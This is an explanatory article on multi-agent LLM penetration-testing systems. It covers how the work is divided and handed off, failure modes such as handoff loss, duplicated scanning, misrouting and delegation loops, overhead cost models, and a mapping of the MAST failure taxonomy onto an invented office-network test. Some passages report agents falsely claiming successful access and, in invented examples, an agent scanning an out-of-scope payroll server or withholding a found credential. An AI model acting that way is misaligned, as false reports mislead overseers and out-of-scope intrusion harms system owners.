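# Coordination overhead and handoff failures in multi-agent penetration-testing systems

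## How a penetration test is divided among agents, and what must pass between them

A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack in which testers look for exploitable weaknesses in a computer system or network before a real attacker finds them. The owner and the testers agree beforehand on a scope, which defines the machines the testers may touch. Most tests then follow the same broad course. During reconnaissance, the testers map the target's machines, open ports and software versions. They scan these for vulnerabilities and exploit some of them to gain access. They may then extend that access to a more powerful account on the same machine (privilege escalation) or to other machines (lateral movement). Finally, they write a report. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *VulnBot*, put the average length of a test at about ten days, of which reconnaissance often takes four to six.

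Since 2023 researchers have given more and more of this work to large language models. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collects 81 papers, two of them from 2023 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Early systems such as PentestGPT only gave advice, and a person typed the commands and pasted the output back in. Newer systems are agents, which run the tools themselves in a loop. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) breaks that loop into five steps. The model writes out what to do next and why, then selects a tool. Software outside the model executes the action, the result comes back as text, and the model begins again with the new text in its input.

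A model's context is all the text it can see at a given step, and its length is limited. Penetration testing fills the context quickly because scanners and code-analysis tools produce long outputs, so designers limit what they include. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) trims every tool output to 25,000 characters and shows some of its agents only the last five actions with their results. An agent loses any information that is no longer in its context, unless a file or database still holds it and the agent looks there.

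### Why designers split the work

In their history of the field, He and colleagues write that single agents with tools did well on short engagements, but on long ones the context piled up until the model's reasoning got worse. Kong and colleagues tried to measure the problem before building their own system. They ran two open models, Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B, on the basic exercises of the AutoPenBench benchmark, 220 runs in all, and sorted the failures by cause. The most common cause was loss of session context, which accounted for 86 of 203 failures (42%). In the exploitation phase, the models often lost track of machines they had already scanned.

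The figure probably overstates forgetting, because Kong and colleagues also describe reconnaissance failures in which the model misunderstood the user's opening description rather than losing a fact partway through. Even so, lost context accounts for 31 of 78 failures in the exploitation phase, when the model had earlier context to forget.

Splitting the work shortens each agent's context. A specialist's context contains its own task and the output of its own tools, while the manager's contains results, so the manager can keep track of the whole test. Splitting the work also lets designers fit the prompt and tools to each role. In VulnBot, for instance, the reconnaissance agent gets network-discovery tools and the exploitation agent gets an exploit framework. Udeshi and colleagues also limit their manager's tools so that it has to delegate. It can run commands to look around, but it lacks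 the tools for creating files and taking programs apart.

Another reason to use several agents is that they can work in parallel. Alias Robotics' *Architecture*, a page of documentation for the CAI framework, gives the example of agents scanning different network addresses at once, provided that their tasks don't depend on each other. Tasks are independent early in a penetration test, when there are many machines to scan, but much less so later, when each step needs something that an earlier step found. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a general guide for agent developers, advises splitting work only where the next branch needs different instructions, tools or policy.

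When a penetration test is split among agents, they have to pass each other the facts they find, such as passwords. A single agent that finds a password already has it in its context, though it may still use it badly later.

### What a handoff must carry

In a hypothetical example, a company authorises a test of its office network. The reconnaissance agent reads a backup script on a workstation and finds the password of a service account, which is used by software rather than a person. The password works on one file server. That server accepts connections only from one intermediate host, and the company will change the password at 02:00. The payroll server is on the same network, but the company has excluded it from the test.

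The reconnaissance agent finishes its task and sends its manager one line: "Found a working service-account password; file server access confirmed." The table compares that line with everything in the agent's context at the time.

| What the next agent needs | Full record | In the one-line summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | File server FS-02 | Partly: no name |
| Finding | Readable password in a backup script on workstation WS-11 | Partly: no location |
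| Evidence | Saved copies of the script and of the successful login at 14:10 | Missing |
| Credential, with its account and host | Account svc-backup; password in a file of the test's secrets; works on FS-02 only | Partly: no account, no password, no limit to one host |
| Session and expiry | Login session open until 22:10; password valid until 02:00 | Missing |
| Network route | Through intermediate host JUMP-01 only | Missing |
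| Failed attempts | Mail server and database server each refused the password once | Missing |
| Scope limits | Payroll server PAY-01 is out of scope: no scanning, no login | Missing |

Everything in the summary is true, but a sensible manager could still make mistakes by acting on it. The manager could tell an exploitation agent to try the password on every server it can find, which would repeat two refused logins and perhaps lock the account. It could send an agent straight to the file server without going through the intermediate host, in which case the connection would fail and the agent might report that the password was wrong. Or it could put the file server at the end of a long queue and not return to it until after 02:00.

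The evidence also matters because agents sometimes wrongly report "access confirmed." With the saved login, another agent can check the access and treat it as a validated finding.

Scope is a special case because it normally passes from the manager down to the specialists. The manager received the list of forbidden machines at the start and may well still have it, but a specialist that begins with an empty context sees only what the manager writes into its task. If the manager passes on "try this password on other servers" and leaves out the payroll exclusion, the specialist cannot tell that one of those servers is off limits. Most losses in the table waste time and money, but losing a scope restriction can lead to an unauthorised intrusion.

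### Four ways of passing work on

How much of the record survives depends on the channel, and designers have built quite different ones. Four systems from 2025 show the range.

Of the systems discussed here, D-CIPHER passes the least information between agents. Udeshi and colleagues built it to solve security puzzles, with a managing agent called the Planner and a series of specialists called Executors. When the Planner delegates a task, the framework pauses the Planner and starts a new Executor with a fresh conversation history. The Executor works for up to 100 rounds and then returns a summary, after which the framework shuts down the Executor and resumes the Planner. If the Executor runs out of rounds without writing a summary, it gets one last prompt to do so. If it still doesn't write one, the Planner receives only a warning.

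The Planner therefore never receives the commands the Executor ran or their raw output, and it cannot question the Executor, which no longer exists. The next Executor receives even less, only the details that the Planner copied into the new task. In the invented case, the Executor's summary and the Planner's new task description would both have to include the network route for the next Executor to receive it. All D-CIPHER agents work in the same Linux environment, which partly remedies the problem because an Executor can open files that an earlier one saved.

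D-CIPHER's scoring rule suggests that specialists sometimes fail to pass answers to the Planner. Only the Planner can submit an answer, but Udeshi and colleagues count a puzzle as solved if the correct answer appears anywhere in any agent's conversation. They explain that this covers cases where a specialist finds the answer and does not pass it on, though they do not say how often this happened. The rule is reasonable for measuring puzzle-solving skill, but it means that D-CIPHER's published success rates include puzzles where the last handoff failed.

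In CAI, by contrast, a handoff transfers control from one agent to another. CAI is an open-source framework for building security agents, developed by the Spanish company Alias Robotics (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., *CAI*, 2025). The first agent calls a transfer function as it would any other tool, and the second agent takes over. By default, the second agent sees the entire previous conversation, according to Alias Robotics' *Handoffs*. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes the same default for its general agent toolkit. A separate OpenAI guide contrasts this kind of transfer with a lead agent that calls specialists as tools, stays in control and combines their outputs itself, which is closer to what D-CIPHER does.

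With the full history, the receiver in the invented case would have everything in the table, including the two refused logins. It would also have every other page of scanner output that the first agent had read, which brings back the long context that the split was supposed to avoid. Developers can attach a filter that removes part of the history before the transfer, and CAI includes one that strips out all tool calls. This filter makes the history much shorter, but in the invented case it would remove the login attempts and keep only whatever the reconnaissance agent had said about the password in its own messages. CAI also lets agents run in parallel with either shared or separate contexts, so knowing that a system uses CAI is not enough to tell what a given receiver can see.

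The formal definition of a CAI team separates choosing the next agent from passing it information, though the word "handoff" can cover both. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues define a handoff as a function H: A × T → A, which takes an agent from the set of agents A and a task from the set of tasks T, and returns the agent that will do the task next. Communication is a separate function, C: A × A → M, which takes a sender and a receiver and returns a message from the set M. Sending the file-server job to an agent without network tools would be an error in H. Sending it to the right agent without the name of the intermediate host would be an error in C, which could happen even if H were perfect.

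Kong and colleagues' VulnBot divides the test into fixed reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation phases, each with its own agent role and plan. Between phases, a Summarizer module condenses the findings (open ports, software versions, likely vulnerabilities) and passes the summary to the next phase's planner. It also records the state of the shell, the command session on the target, so that if an earlier phase gained a login as an ordinary user, the next phase can plan from there.

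The design originally had five phases. Kong and colleagues cut it to three after finding that critical information from early phases was often lost or diluted along the way, since each phase needs facts from all the phases before it. This is plausible because a reconnaissance finding has to pass through four summaries to reach the end of a five-phase chain, compared with two in a three-phase chain. However, Kong and colleagues give no measurements for the five-phase version, so the size of the loss is unknown.

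VulnBot gives the receiving agent a summary instead of the raw output. When a tool's output exceeds 8,000 characters, a model first extracts the key points, and the Summarizer later works from those. As Kong and colleagues describe it, the Summarizer passes on key information from tasks that succeeded. The password and the open session would therefore have a fair chance of getting through, but the refused logins on the mail and database servers would probably be lost because they belong to tasks that failed.

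*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system for testing web applications. A Coordinator plans the job and assigns parts of it to Sandbox agents. A Validation agent runs each candidate exploit and returns pass or fail with evidence. Each Sandbox agent has its own context, but all agents on a job share one container, an isolated virtual workspace where login cookies, credentials, downloaded files and scan results remain from one subtask to the next. When the job ends, the system deletes the container and its secrets and keeps only the evidence and minimal logs.

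David and Gervais call this isolation of the model's context combined with sharing of system state. It solves one part of the problem well, because a password in a file stays unchanged as work passes from agent to agent. But the receiving agent cannot see the file in its context, so it has to look for the file or be told that it exists. A session cookie in the container also does not include all the conditions on its use. An agent has to write down separately that the session ends at 22:10 and that the payroll server is forbidden.

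MAPTA's headline result is that it solved 76.9% of 104 web challenges. David and Gervais ran those challenges with the Coordinator alone because they considered the applications fairly simple and thought a single agent would be enough, so the result does not test the division of work or handoffs between agents. They used the full team for their assessments of real open-source applications.

### Where researchers test these systems

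Most experiments use practice targets, and these differ a good deal in how much coordination they demand.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks are competition puzzles. Each hides a secret string, the flag, behind a weakness such as poor encryption or a flawed program, and whoever produces the flag has solved the task. These tasks are popular because scoring is automatic. He and colleagues point out that a CTF task usually presents one target, already identified, with no active defences. Agents may also have memorised the answers. He and colleagues cite a comparison of the same agent on an old task set and in live competitions, which found 71 cases where the agent retrieved a flag from its training data; without those cases, the average success rate fell by 29%. Because the score is all or nothing, it also doesn't distinguish a team that lacked the skill from one that found the answer but lost it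 in a handoff between agents.

The XBOW web challenges are 104 CTF tasks published by the security company XBOW, each a small web application. David and Gervais gave the agent only a web address and a short description, with no source code. Their set covers 13 types of vulnerability, including faulty access control and several kinds of injection, where an attacker smuggles commands into an input field. Because each challenge is a single application, the agent has no routes through intermediate hosts to remember, but it may need to remember cookies and logins.

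Hack The Box is an online training platform best known for its "machines", complete virtual computers that a player must break into and take over. The player usually has to find a service, get in as an ordinary user, and then escalate to administrator. The platform also offers stand-alone puzzles, and results under its name can refer to either. For example, the "HackTheBox" set in the D-CIPHER evaluation consists of 30 cryptography and 20 reverse-engineering puzzles and contains no machines.

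VulnHub is a collection of deliberately vulnerable virtual machines that anyone can download and run locally. Kong and colleagues drew their "real-world" targets from a benchmark built on 13 of them. Like Hack The Box machines, VulnHub machines test whether a system retains facts from reconnaissance through to the final privilege escalation, though usually on one host.

GOAD (Game of Active Directory) comes closest to the invented case. It is a practice network of five Windows servers in three domains. A domain is a group of machines that share a directory of accounts and permissions. GOAD's makers left weaknesses in the way accounts, machines and domains trust each other. A password from one server may open a second server and fail on a third, so an agent that receives the password also needs to know whose it is and where it works.

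## Four coordination failures and a calculation of their cost

A team of agents can fail even when each agent does its own part well, because dividing the work and handing it off can introduce mistakes. Handoff loss occurs when a sender has a fact or constraint that the receiver needs, but the receiver gets it in altered form or not at all. Duplicated scanning occurs when one agent probes something another agent has already covered, with no new purpose. Misrouting means assigning a subtask to an agent that lacks the role, tools or information for it. In a delegation loop, agents keep creating or returning subtasks without progress until a limit stops them.

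The calculations below show how quickly each failure can grow. They use illustrative probabilities, not measured ones, and some of their assumptions don't hold for real teams.

### Handoff loss

In the office-network example, the one-line summary leaves out the account name, the password and the route through JUMP-01. The manager writes the next task from that summary, so it cannot pass these details on, and the exploitation agent fails to reach the file server.

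An auditor can find such a loss in a trace by looking for the missing detail first in what the sender had seen before the handoff, then in the message to the receiver. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models build AI agents, applies this kind of test to a system in which a manager passes coding work to a sub-agent as free text. A failure counts as a handoff loss if the manager had a required field name but never included it in a call to the sub-agent. It counts as an elicitation gap if the manager never obtained the name, and as an implementation error if the sub-agent had the name and still made the mistake. Handoff losses affected 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). The true number may be higher, because a failure counted as an implementation error even when the sub-agent received the detail only after writing the code.

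Under these rules, the office-network failure would count as an elicitation gap because the manager never learned the route, even though the reconnaissance agent knew it. The auditor of a penetration-testing team therefore has to apply the test to the reports agents send the manager as well as to the tasks the manager assigns.

Searching for names also misses constraints that survive in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes handoffs in which a summary turns a stop into a caveat, or delegation turns a named duty into an optional check. For example, "PAY-01 is out of scope: no scanning, no login" might become "take care around PAY-01", which keeps the name but drops the prohibition.

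As a simple model, suppose that each fact survives each handoff with probability r, independently of the other facts and of earlier handoffs, and that the last agent needs three facts, such as the account, the password and the route. The chance that all three survive k handoffs is r^(3k). With r = 0.95 and k = 4, that is 0.95^12, or about 54%. The last agent therefore lacks at least one fact it needs about 46% of the time, even though each summary keeps 95% of the facts on average.

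However, losses are often correlated. An agent that forgets to name the account will probably leave out the password too. If the three facts always survive or disappear together, the chance that all three survive four handoffs is 0.95^4, or 81%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) also multiplies success probabilities, in a model of when to split a long task among agents. At every task length, the single agent did as well as the model predicted or up to five percentage points better, as one would expect if failures cluster on hard tasks.

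The source of each summary also matters. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), chains of agents played small text games with hidden rules, and each agent left a 300-character note for the next. Replacing an agent did not reduce performance if the new one received the complete record. Most of the performance loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writers could also read the record of all earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest.

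In the model above, this means compressing the facts once instead of four times, which raises the chance of keeping all three from 54% to 86% (0.95^3). The benefit may be smaller for passwords than for Liu's rules, because an agent had to work out a rule from several games but can copy a password exactly from a script.

The receiver may rediscover a lost fact. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents partway through a task and gave the files to a successor, with or without an account of the earlier work. When the same model did both parts, the successor needed a median of 99 recorded actions and tool results with the files alone, and 53 with a summary. Its success rate differed much less, at 46.4% with the files alone and 51.4% with a summary. If rediscovery always worked, the 46% chance of failure in the first calculation would become a 46% chance of extra work.

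An agent in a penetration test can't always recover lost information by exploring the network. It could find JUMP-01 again that way, but it would learn about the 02:00 password change only when the password stopped working. It could never learn from the network that the payroll server is out of scope, because the server would answer a scan like any other machine. Scope limits therefore need a much higher r than facts about the target.

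### Duplicated scanning

Suppose the manager asks one agent to map the office servers and another to look for shared folders. Both start with an empty context, and both scan FS-02. Later, the exploitation agent repeats the two refused logins, which the summary didn't include.

Duplication appears in a trace as two actions with the same target and the same kind of probe, where the later one serves no new purpose. Comparing the text of the actions can miss duplicates, since one agent may use a machine's name and the other its network address. The auditor also has to check where each probe came from. A second scan of FS-02, run from JUMP-01, may serve a new purpose by showing services that an ordinary workstation cannot reach.

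Besides using tokens, repeated tool calls create noise and strain the network. For this reason, *PentestJudge* (2025), which uses language models to grade penetration-testing agents, includes a requirement not to repeat calls for data that an earlier scan has already acquired. *SoK* (2025), a review of security agents, finds that reconnaissance agents now remember what they have already seen to avoid duplicates. That memory prevents duplicates across a team only if the other agents can read it.

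To estimate the waste, suppose n agents each independently pick m of N hosts at random and scan them. Each agent misses a given host with probability 1 − m/N, and all n agents miss it with probability (1 − m/N)^n, so the team covers N(1 − (1 − m/N)^n) hosts on average. With 100 hosts and four agents scanning 40 each, the team makes 160 scans and covers about 87 hosts. A fifth agent would add 40 scans but only about five new hosts.

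Real agents that share a model and similar instructions may all start with the hosts that look most promising, which would make them overlap more than agents choosing at random. A manager that assigns each agent its own block of addresses would remove the overlap.

Some repetition is useful. If a scan has a 10% chance of missing an open port, two scans with independent errors have a 1% chance of both missing it. But accidental repetition distributes the extra scans poorly. In the example above, about 52 hosts get two or more scans while 13 get none. With a shared list, 100 scans would cover every host and leave 60 for deliberate rechecks.

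The list has to show work in progress as well as finished work, or two agents that start at the same time will still duplicate each other's work. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a system for long tasks in which parallel workers lock an item before processing it, so that no other worker takes it.

### Misrouting

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of problems that developers report, defines an agent-selection issue as a failure to identify and assign the most appropriate specialist for a task. Suppose the team in the office-network example includes a web-application specialist. The manager sees "file server access confirmed" and asks this specialist to examine the server. The specialist has tools for testing websites, finds no website, and reports "not vulnerable". The manager closes the lead, although the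 service-account password would have opened the server.

The trace would show a specialist without the tools for the task, a series of actions that never test the password, and a negative report that the manager accepts. Without the list of actions, the mistake is hard to see. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) makes the same point about AI tools that scan source code. A report with no findings can mean that the code is clean, the model missed the flaw, or the flaw never reached the model, and the report usually looks the same in all three cases.

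According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration-testing systems, the manager agent assigns work to specialists but doesn't carry out attacks itself. It relies on the specialists' reports alone, so it can't easily notice problems.

A specialist that works correctly can also close a true lead if it lacks information. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that blame a failure on the wrong cause and abandon a viable path too early. An exploitation agent that doesn't know about JUMP-01 could easily make this mistake.

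The effect of misrouting depends heavily on what the wrong specialist reports. Suppose the manager has 20 true leads and picks the right specialist 90% of the time, independently on each try. The right specialist always confirms the lead. The wrong one reports either "not my task", in which case the manager tries again, or "not vulnerable", in which case the manager drops the lead.

| How often a wrong specialist reports "not my task" | Average assignments | True leads confirmed | True leads closed |
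|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 22.2 | 20 | 0 |
| Half the time | 21.1 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| Never | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The team that loses two vulnerabilities also makes the fewest assignments. A comparison that looked only at cost would rank it best.

The table assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A manager that chose from a misleading description will probably repeat its choice unless the "not my task" reply includes a reason. *OrchestraBench* (2026) tested routing methods on 26 cases, ten of which had missing or misleading labels but a clear description. Label matching misrouted all ten, while methods that read the description routed all ten correctly. The test is small, and its designers made those ten cases as hard as possible for label matching. It still suggests how handoff loss could cause misrouting, because a manager with a one-line summary has little description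 to read.

### Delegation loops

Suppose the manager assigns the exploitation agent to log in to the file server. The exploitation agent cannot connect, so it requests a route from the reconnaissance agent. The reconnaissance agent finds that the server refuses connections from its own machine, classifies this as an access problem, and returns the task to the exploitation agent. Each step is reasonable on its own, but neither agent gains new information. The trace repeats nearly the same task description, with no new results from the target in between.

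Branching delegation can also create too many agents. If every agent splits its task into b subtasks and gives each to a new agent, down to depth d, the total number of agents is 1 + b + b² + … + b^d. With b = 3, a depth of 2 gives 13 agents and a depth of 5 gives 364. If each agent's instructions take up 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the 364 agents read 728,000 tokens of instructions before doing any work. This is a worst case because it assumes that every agent above the last level delegates.

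A depth limit controls this growth. *Springdrift* (2026), a design for long-running agents, sets the limit at 3 by default, which would allow at most 40 agents if each agent created three subtasks.

The same depth limit may not stop two agents from passing a task back and forth. It would help only if each transfer were a nested call, with the first agent waiting for the second to finish. If each transfer instead replaces the current agent, as in CAI, the depth never increases and there are only ever two agents. Token use still rises, and it rises faster than the number of transfers if each agent receives the full history. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the agents read 1.275 million tokens in total over 50 turns.

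*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that a limit has to cover the path that repeats. A cap on the turns within one agent doesn't stop an outer loop that keeps restarting the agent. For instance, D-CIPHER's limit of 100 rounds per Executor wouldn't by itself stop a Planner from launching one Executor after another.

Hou and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. Of these loops, 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The search covered agent software in general, and because it examined only code, it doesn't show how often such loops happen in use. It also excluded cases where agents make no progress but the code gives no sign of it. The file-server loop would be one of these cases if a limit eventually stopped it.

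Ehrlich and Blackman describe a loop in which an agent gives its whole task to a new agent with an identical prompt, which then does the same. Before a sub-agent in their system can delegate, it must state which part of its task it will hand over and which part it will keep. If it would keep nothing, the system rejects the request. They argue that the task must therefore shrink at each level, so a depth limit is unnecessary. They saw no runaway delegation in their tests.

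The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the agent's own description of what it keeps, and an agent could keep something trivial. The rule also doesn't apply when an agent splits a task into parallel parts, so it doesn't limit the branching that produces 364 agents.

### When a team repays its overhead

All four failures add to a team's costs, but so does coordination that works as intended. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) defines the cost of coordination as the total length of the agents' messages plus a fixed cost for each round. The formula counts each message once, so it leaves out the cost of rereading the growing message history at every turn.

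Coordination overhead compares the whole cost of a team with that of one agent on the same task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define it as

O = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%,

where T is the amount of computation used. A team that uses 300,000 tokens where one agent uses 100,000 has an overhead of 200%. In tasks outside penetration testing, Kim and colleagues measured overheads from 58% to 515%, depending on the topology.

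Whether the overhead is worthwhile depends on what the team finds. With O written as a fraction (200% is 2) and F as the number of validated findings, the team's cost per finding is lower than a single agent's only if F_team / F_single is greater than 1 + O. At 200% overhead, the team must find more than three times as much. If a single agent already finds half of the vulnerabilities, a team can at most double that, so an overhead above 100% raises the cost per finding. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

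The count here should include validated findings rather than all reported successes. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 360 runs of three penetration-testing systems and found that only 69 of the 132 reported successes were valid.

A client may accept a higher cost per finding if the extra findings are valuable. The team is then worth using when v × (F_team − F_single) > O × C_single, where v is the value of one more finding and C_single is the single agent's cost. If the single agent costs $20 and the overhead is 200%, the team must add more than $40 of value, which one serious vulnerability would easily do. However, the same $40 would buy two more runs of the single agent, so the team should also outperform three single-agent runs.

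In Anchan and Sen's model, splitting work across a team can produce better results once the errors avoided by shortening the context outweigh those caused by handoffs.

In the simplest version, a new agent takes over after every step. The error measure for a step that fails with probability ε is −log(1 − ε), and it rises by λ for each token of context. Each step adds k tokens, each summary is s tokens long, and each handoff adds h to the error measure. A team then does better than a single agent on tasks with more than 2(h + λs)/(λk) steps. With Anchan and Sen's illustrative values (λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02), that means tasks of 22 steps or more.

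If each step added 2,000 tokens instead, as a long scanner output might, the team would use fewer tokens than a single agent from five steps onwards. This assumes the handoffs get no worse, which is doubtful because a summary of the same length would have to cover five times as much text.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on a bookkeeping task, using a small open language model and handing off to a new agent after every five transactions. The team got the final balance right in 64% of 20-transaction ledgers, compared with 49% for the single agent. At 100 transactions, the team got 10% right and the single agent got none. The model's predicted break-even point was ten transactions, but they ran no ledgers shorter than 20, so the test doesn't show that a single agent is better on short tasks. It was also known in advance what the handoff notes should contain, such as the balance and recent transactions.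 A penetration-testing agent often can't tell in advance which facts will matter, so its handoffs would probably lose more information.

The overhead ratio in the bookkeeping test also depends on which tokens one counts. At 20 transactions, the team wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100, the two wrote about the same number, but the single agent read 2 million tokens per ledger and the team read 200,000, so the team's overhead in input tokens was −90%. The single agent read more because it had to reread its whole history at each step.

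## Applying general taxonomies of multi-agent failure to penetration testing

Two auditors who read the same trace may disagree about what went wrong unless they share written definitions. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) provides a set of definitions called MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which many later papers on agents use or adapt. None of the paper's traces came from a penetration test, so anyone who applies MAST to one has to check how well the definitions fit.

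### Where MAST comes from

Cemri and colleagues began with 150 traces from five systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, HyperAgent repairs existing code, and AG2 solved maths problems. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs specialists that each operate one everyday app, such as e-mail. Six experts read the traces without a preset list of failures, noted what went wrong, and merged and split their notes until further traces added nothing new. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them.

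Three annotators then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds they labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The correction matters because most failures are absent from most traces, so two annotators who nearly always answer "absent" will agree often without understanding each other. Kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. The annotators had by then spent about ten hours settling disagreements, so newcomers would probably agree less. In a further round, on two systems that had played no part in building the taxonomy, kappa was 0.79.

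To label more traces, Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some labelled examples to OpenAI's o1 model. It agreed with the human experts 94% of the time (κ = 0.77) and found 77% of the failures they had marked, but about one in six of the failures it reported were false positives. They used it on 1,642 traces from seven systems. Half of these traces are programming tasks and about a quarter are maths problems. Most of the rest are general-knowledge questions or tasks for a general assistant, and only 30 come from AppWorld.

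### The fourteen modes in a penetration test

MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. System design issues (44% of the labelled failures) come from how developers set up roles, instructions and workflow. Inter-agent misalignment (32%) covers breakdowns in communication and coordination. Task verification (24%) covers stopping too early and checking badly. The table gives the shares from the latest version of the paper, with an invented example of each mode set in the office-network test.

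| Group | Failure mode | Share | Example in the office-network test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | An agent scans PAY-01 although its task forbids it |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | The reconnaissance agent starts exploiting FS-02 instead of reporting it |
| System design | Step repetition | 15.7% | An agent scans FS-02 again with no new purpose (duplicated scanning) |
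| System design | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | The framework cuts the route through JUMP-01 out of the manager's context |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Two agents keep returning the file-server task to each other (delegation loop) |
| Misalignment | Conversation reset | 2.2% | An agent restarts midway and begins reconnaissance again |
| Misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The manager does not ask which account the password belongs to |
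| Misalignment | Task derailment | 7.4% | An agent sent to the file server spends its time on an unrelated website |
| Misalignment | Information withholding | 0.85% | The reconnaissance agent finds the password and does not report it |
| Misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The exploitation agent is told about JUMP-01 and connects directly anyway |
| Misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | An agent plans a full port scan and runs a partial one |
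| Verification | Premature termination | 6.2% | The manager writes the final report before anyone tries FS-02 |
| Verification | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | The manager accepts "access confirmed" without a saved login |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | 9.1% | A checker mistakes a login page for a successful login and confirms access |

Duplicated scanning and delegation loops fit the table well, but misrouting does not. The web specialist that found no website on the file server did its job properly, so it did not disobey its role. The manager chose the wrong specialist, and MAST has no mode for that mistake.

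Information lost in a handoff can fall under several failure modes, depending on where it disappeared. The sender may have left it out, the manager may have lost it from its context, or the receiver may have received it but ignored it. Cemri and colleagues warn that these failures look alike on the surface. They found correlations of up to 0.63 between modes with similar symptoms, and suspect that an automated annotator may confuse them.

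A false claim of access can also fall under either of two failure modes. Some of the reported successes that Yu and colleagues rejected rested on unsupported evidence, and others on guessed results. The failure is missing verification if the system made no check, and incorrect verification if it made a check but misread the result. The final report may read the same in both cases.

The shares in the table are a poor guide to how often these failures occur in penetration tests. They add up to about 100%, so each is a share of all labelled failures, not the percentage of runs with that failure. They also depend on the model and the framework. Step repetition, the most common mode, appeared in 196 of 200 runs with CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023. With another open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs. The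 task was the same, so the difference comes from how the two frameworks organise the work.

Information withholding, the mode closest to an agent failing to report a credential, is the rarest, probably because agents that discuss one small program have few facts that only one of them knows. In a penetration test, a reconnaissance agent may be the only one that has seen a password. The "misalignment" group makes up 32% of failures, but this overstates trouble between agents because it includes two modes that can occur in a single agent, drifting off its task and doing something other than what it planned. Without those two modes, the group makes up 12%.

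Some papers still quote figures from an earlier version of the taxonomy paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 42%, 37% and 21% for the three groups. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' handoffs, leaves out the frequencies of individual failure modes because they changed between versions.

### When several labels fit one event

Two failure labels describe the same missing fact, the route through JUMP-01. The reconnaissance agent leaves it out of its one-line summary, which is information withholding. The manager then assigns the next task without asking how to reach the server, which is a failure to ask for clarification.

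Cemri and colleagues illustrate information withholding with a very similar case from AppWorld. The agent in charge of the phone app knew the required username format but did not tell the supervisor. The supervisor did not ask, and logins failed repeatedly until the task failed. Cemri and colleagues chose the label that describes the phone agent's mistake, though the supervisor's failure to ask fits the other label equally well.

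The summary also omits the two refused logins. When the exploitation agent tries them again, its behaviour matches step repetition, but it repeats them because nobody told it they had been refused. If the manager accepts "access confirmed" without evidence, that is missing verification. An auditor who counts labels would now report four failures, although one careless sentence might have caused them all.

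A reasonable rule is to apply the main label to the earliest point at which an agent had the fact and failed to pass it on, and to record everything that follows as a consequence. Even then, the label may place the fault in the wrong component. An agent could report both refused logins in full, and a component such as VulnBot's Summarizer could then drop them. The agent would have withheld nothing, and the Summarizer would need to change.

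### What two taxonomies from October 2026 add

MAST describes individual faults, while *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a group corrects a fault once it has occurred. The researchers studied debates in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. From 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, they derived six categories of failure: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Language models did most of the sorting. As a check, three people each described the errors in 200 debates before seeing the taxonomy, and 93% of the errors they described matched one of its detailed labels.

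Agents failed to recover from errors in 95% of the unsuccessful debates, but this is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends wrong has not corrected its error. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents kept to a wrong understanding of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. After agreeing too early, they were also 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as agents at the same stage of other debates.

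A penetration-testing team could make the same kind of error after an agent skips JUMP-01 and wrongly concludes that the password is bad. MAST can label the missing route, and Pitre and colleagues' categories can label the team's later decision to keep that conclusion and disregard the earlier successful login. Pitre and colleagues also found that groups overruled a correct minority in 13.5% of debates, while a correct minority changed the group's answer in only 5.8%. This is worrying for a team in which one specialist may hold the only relevant evidence.

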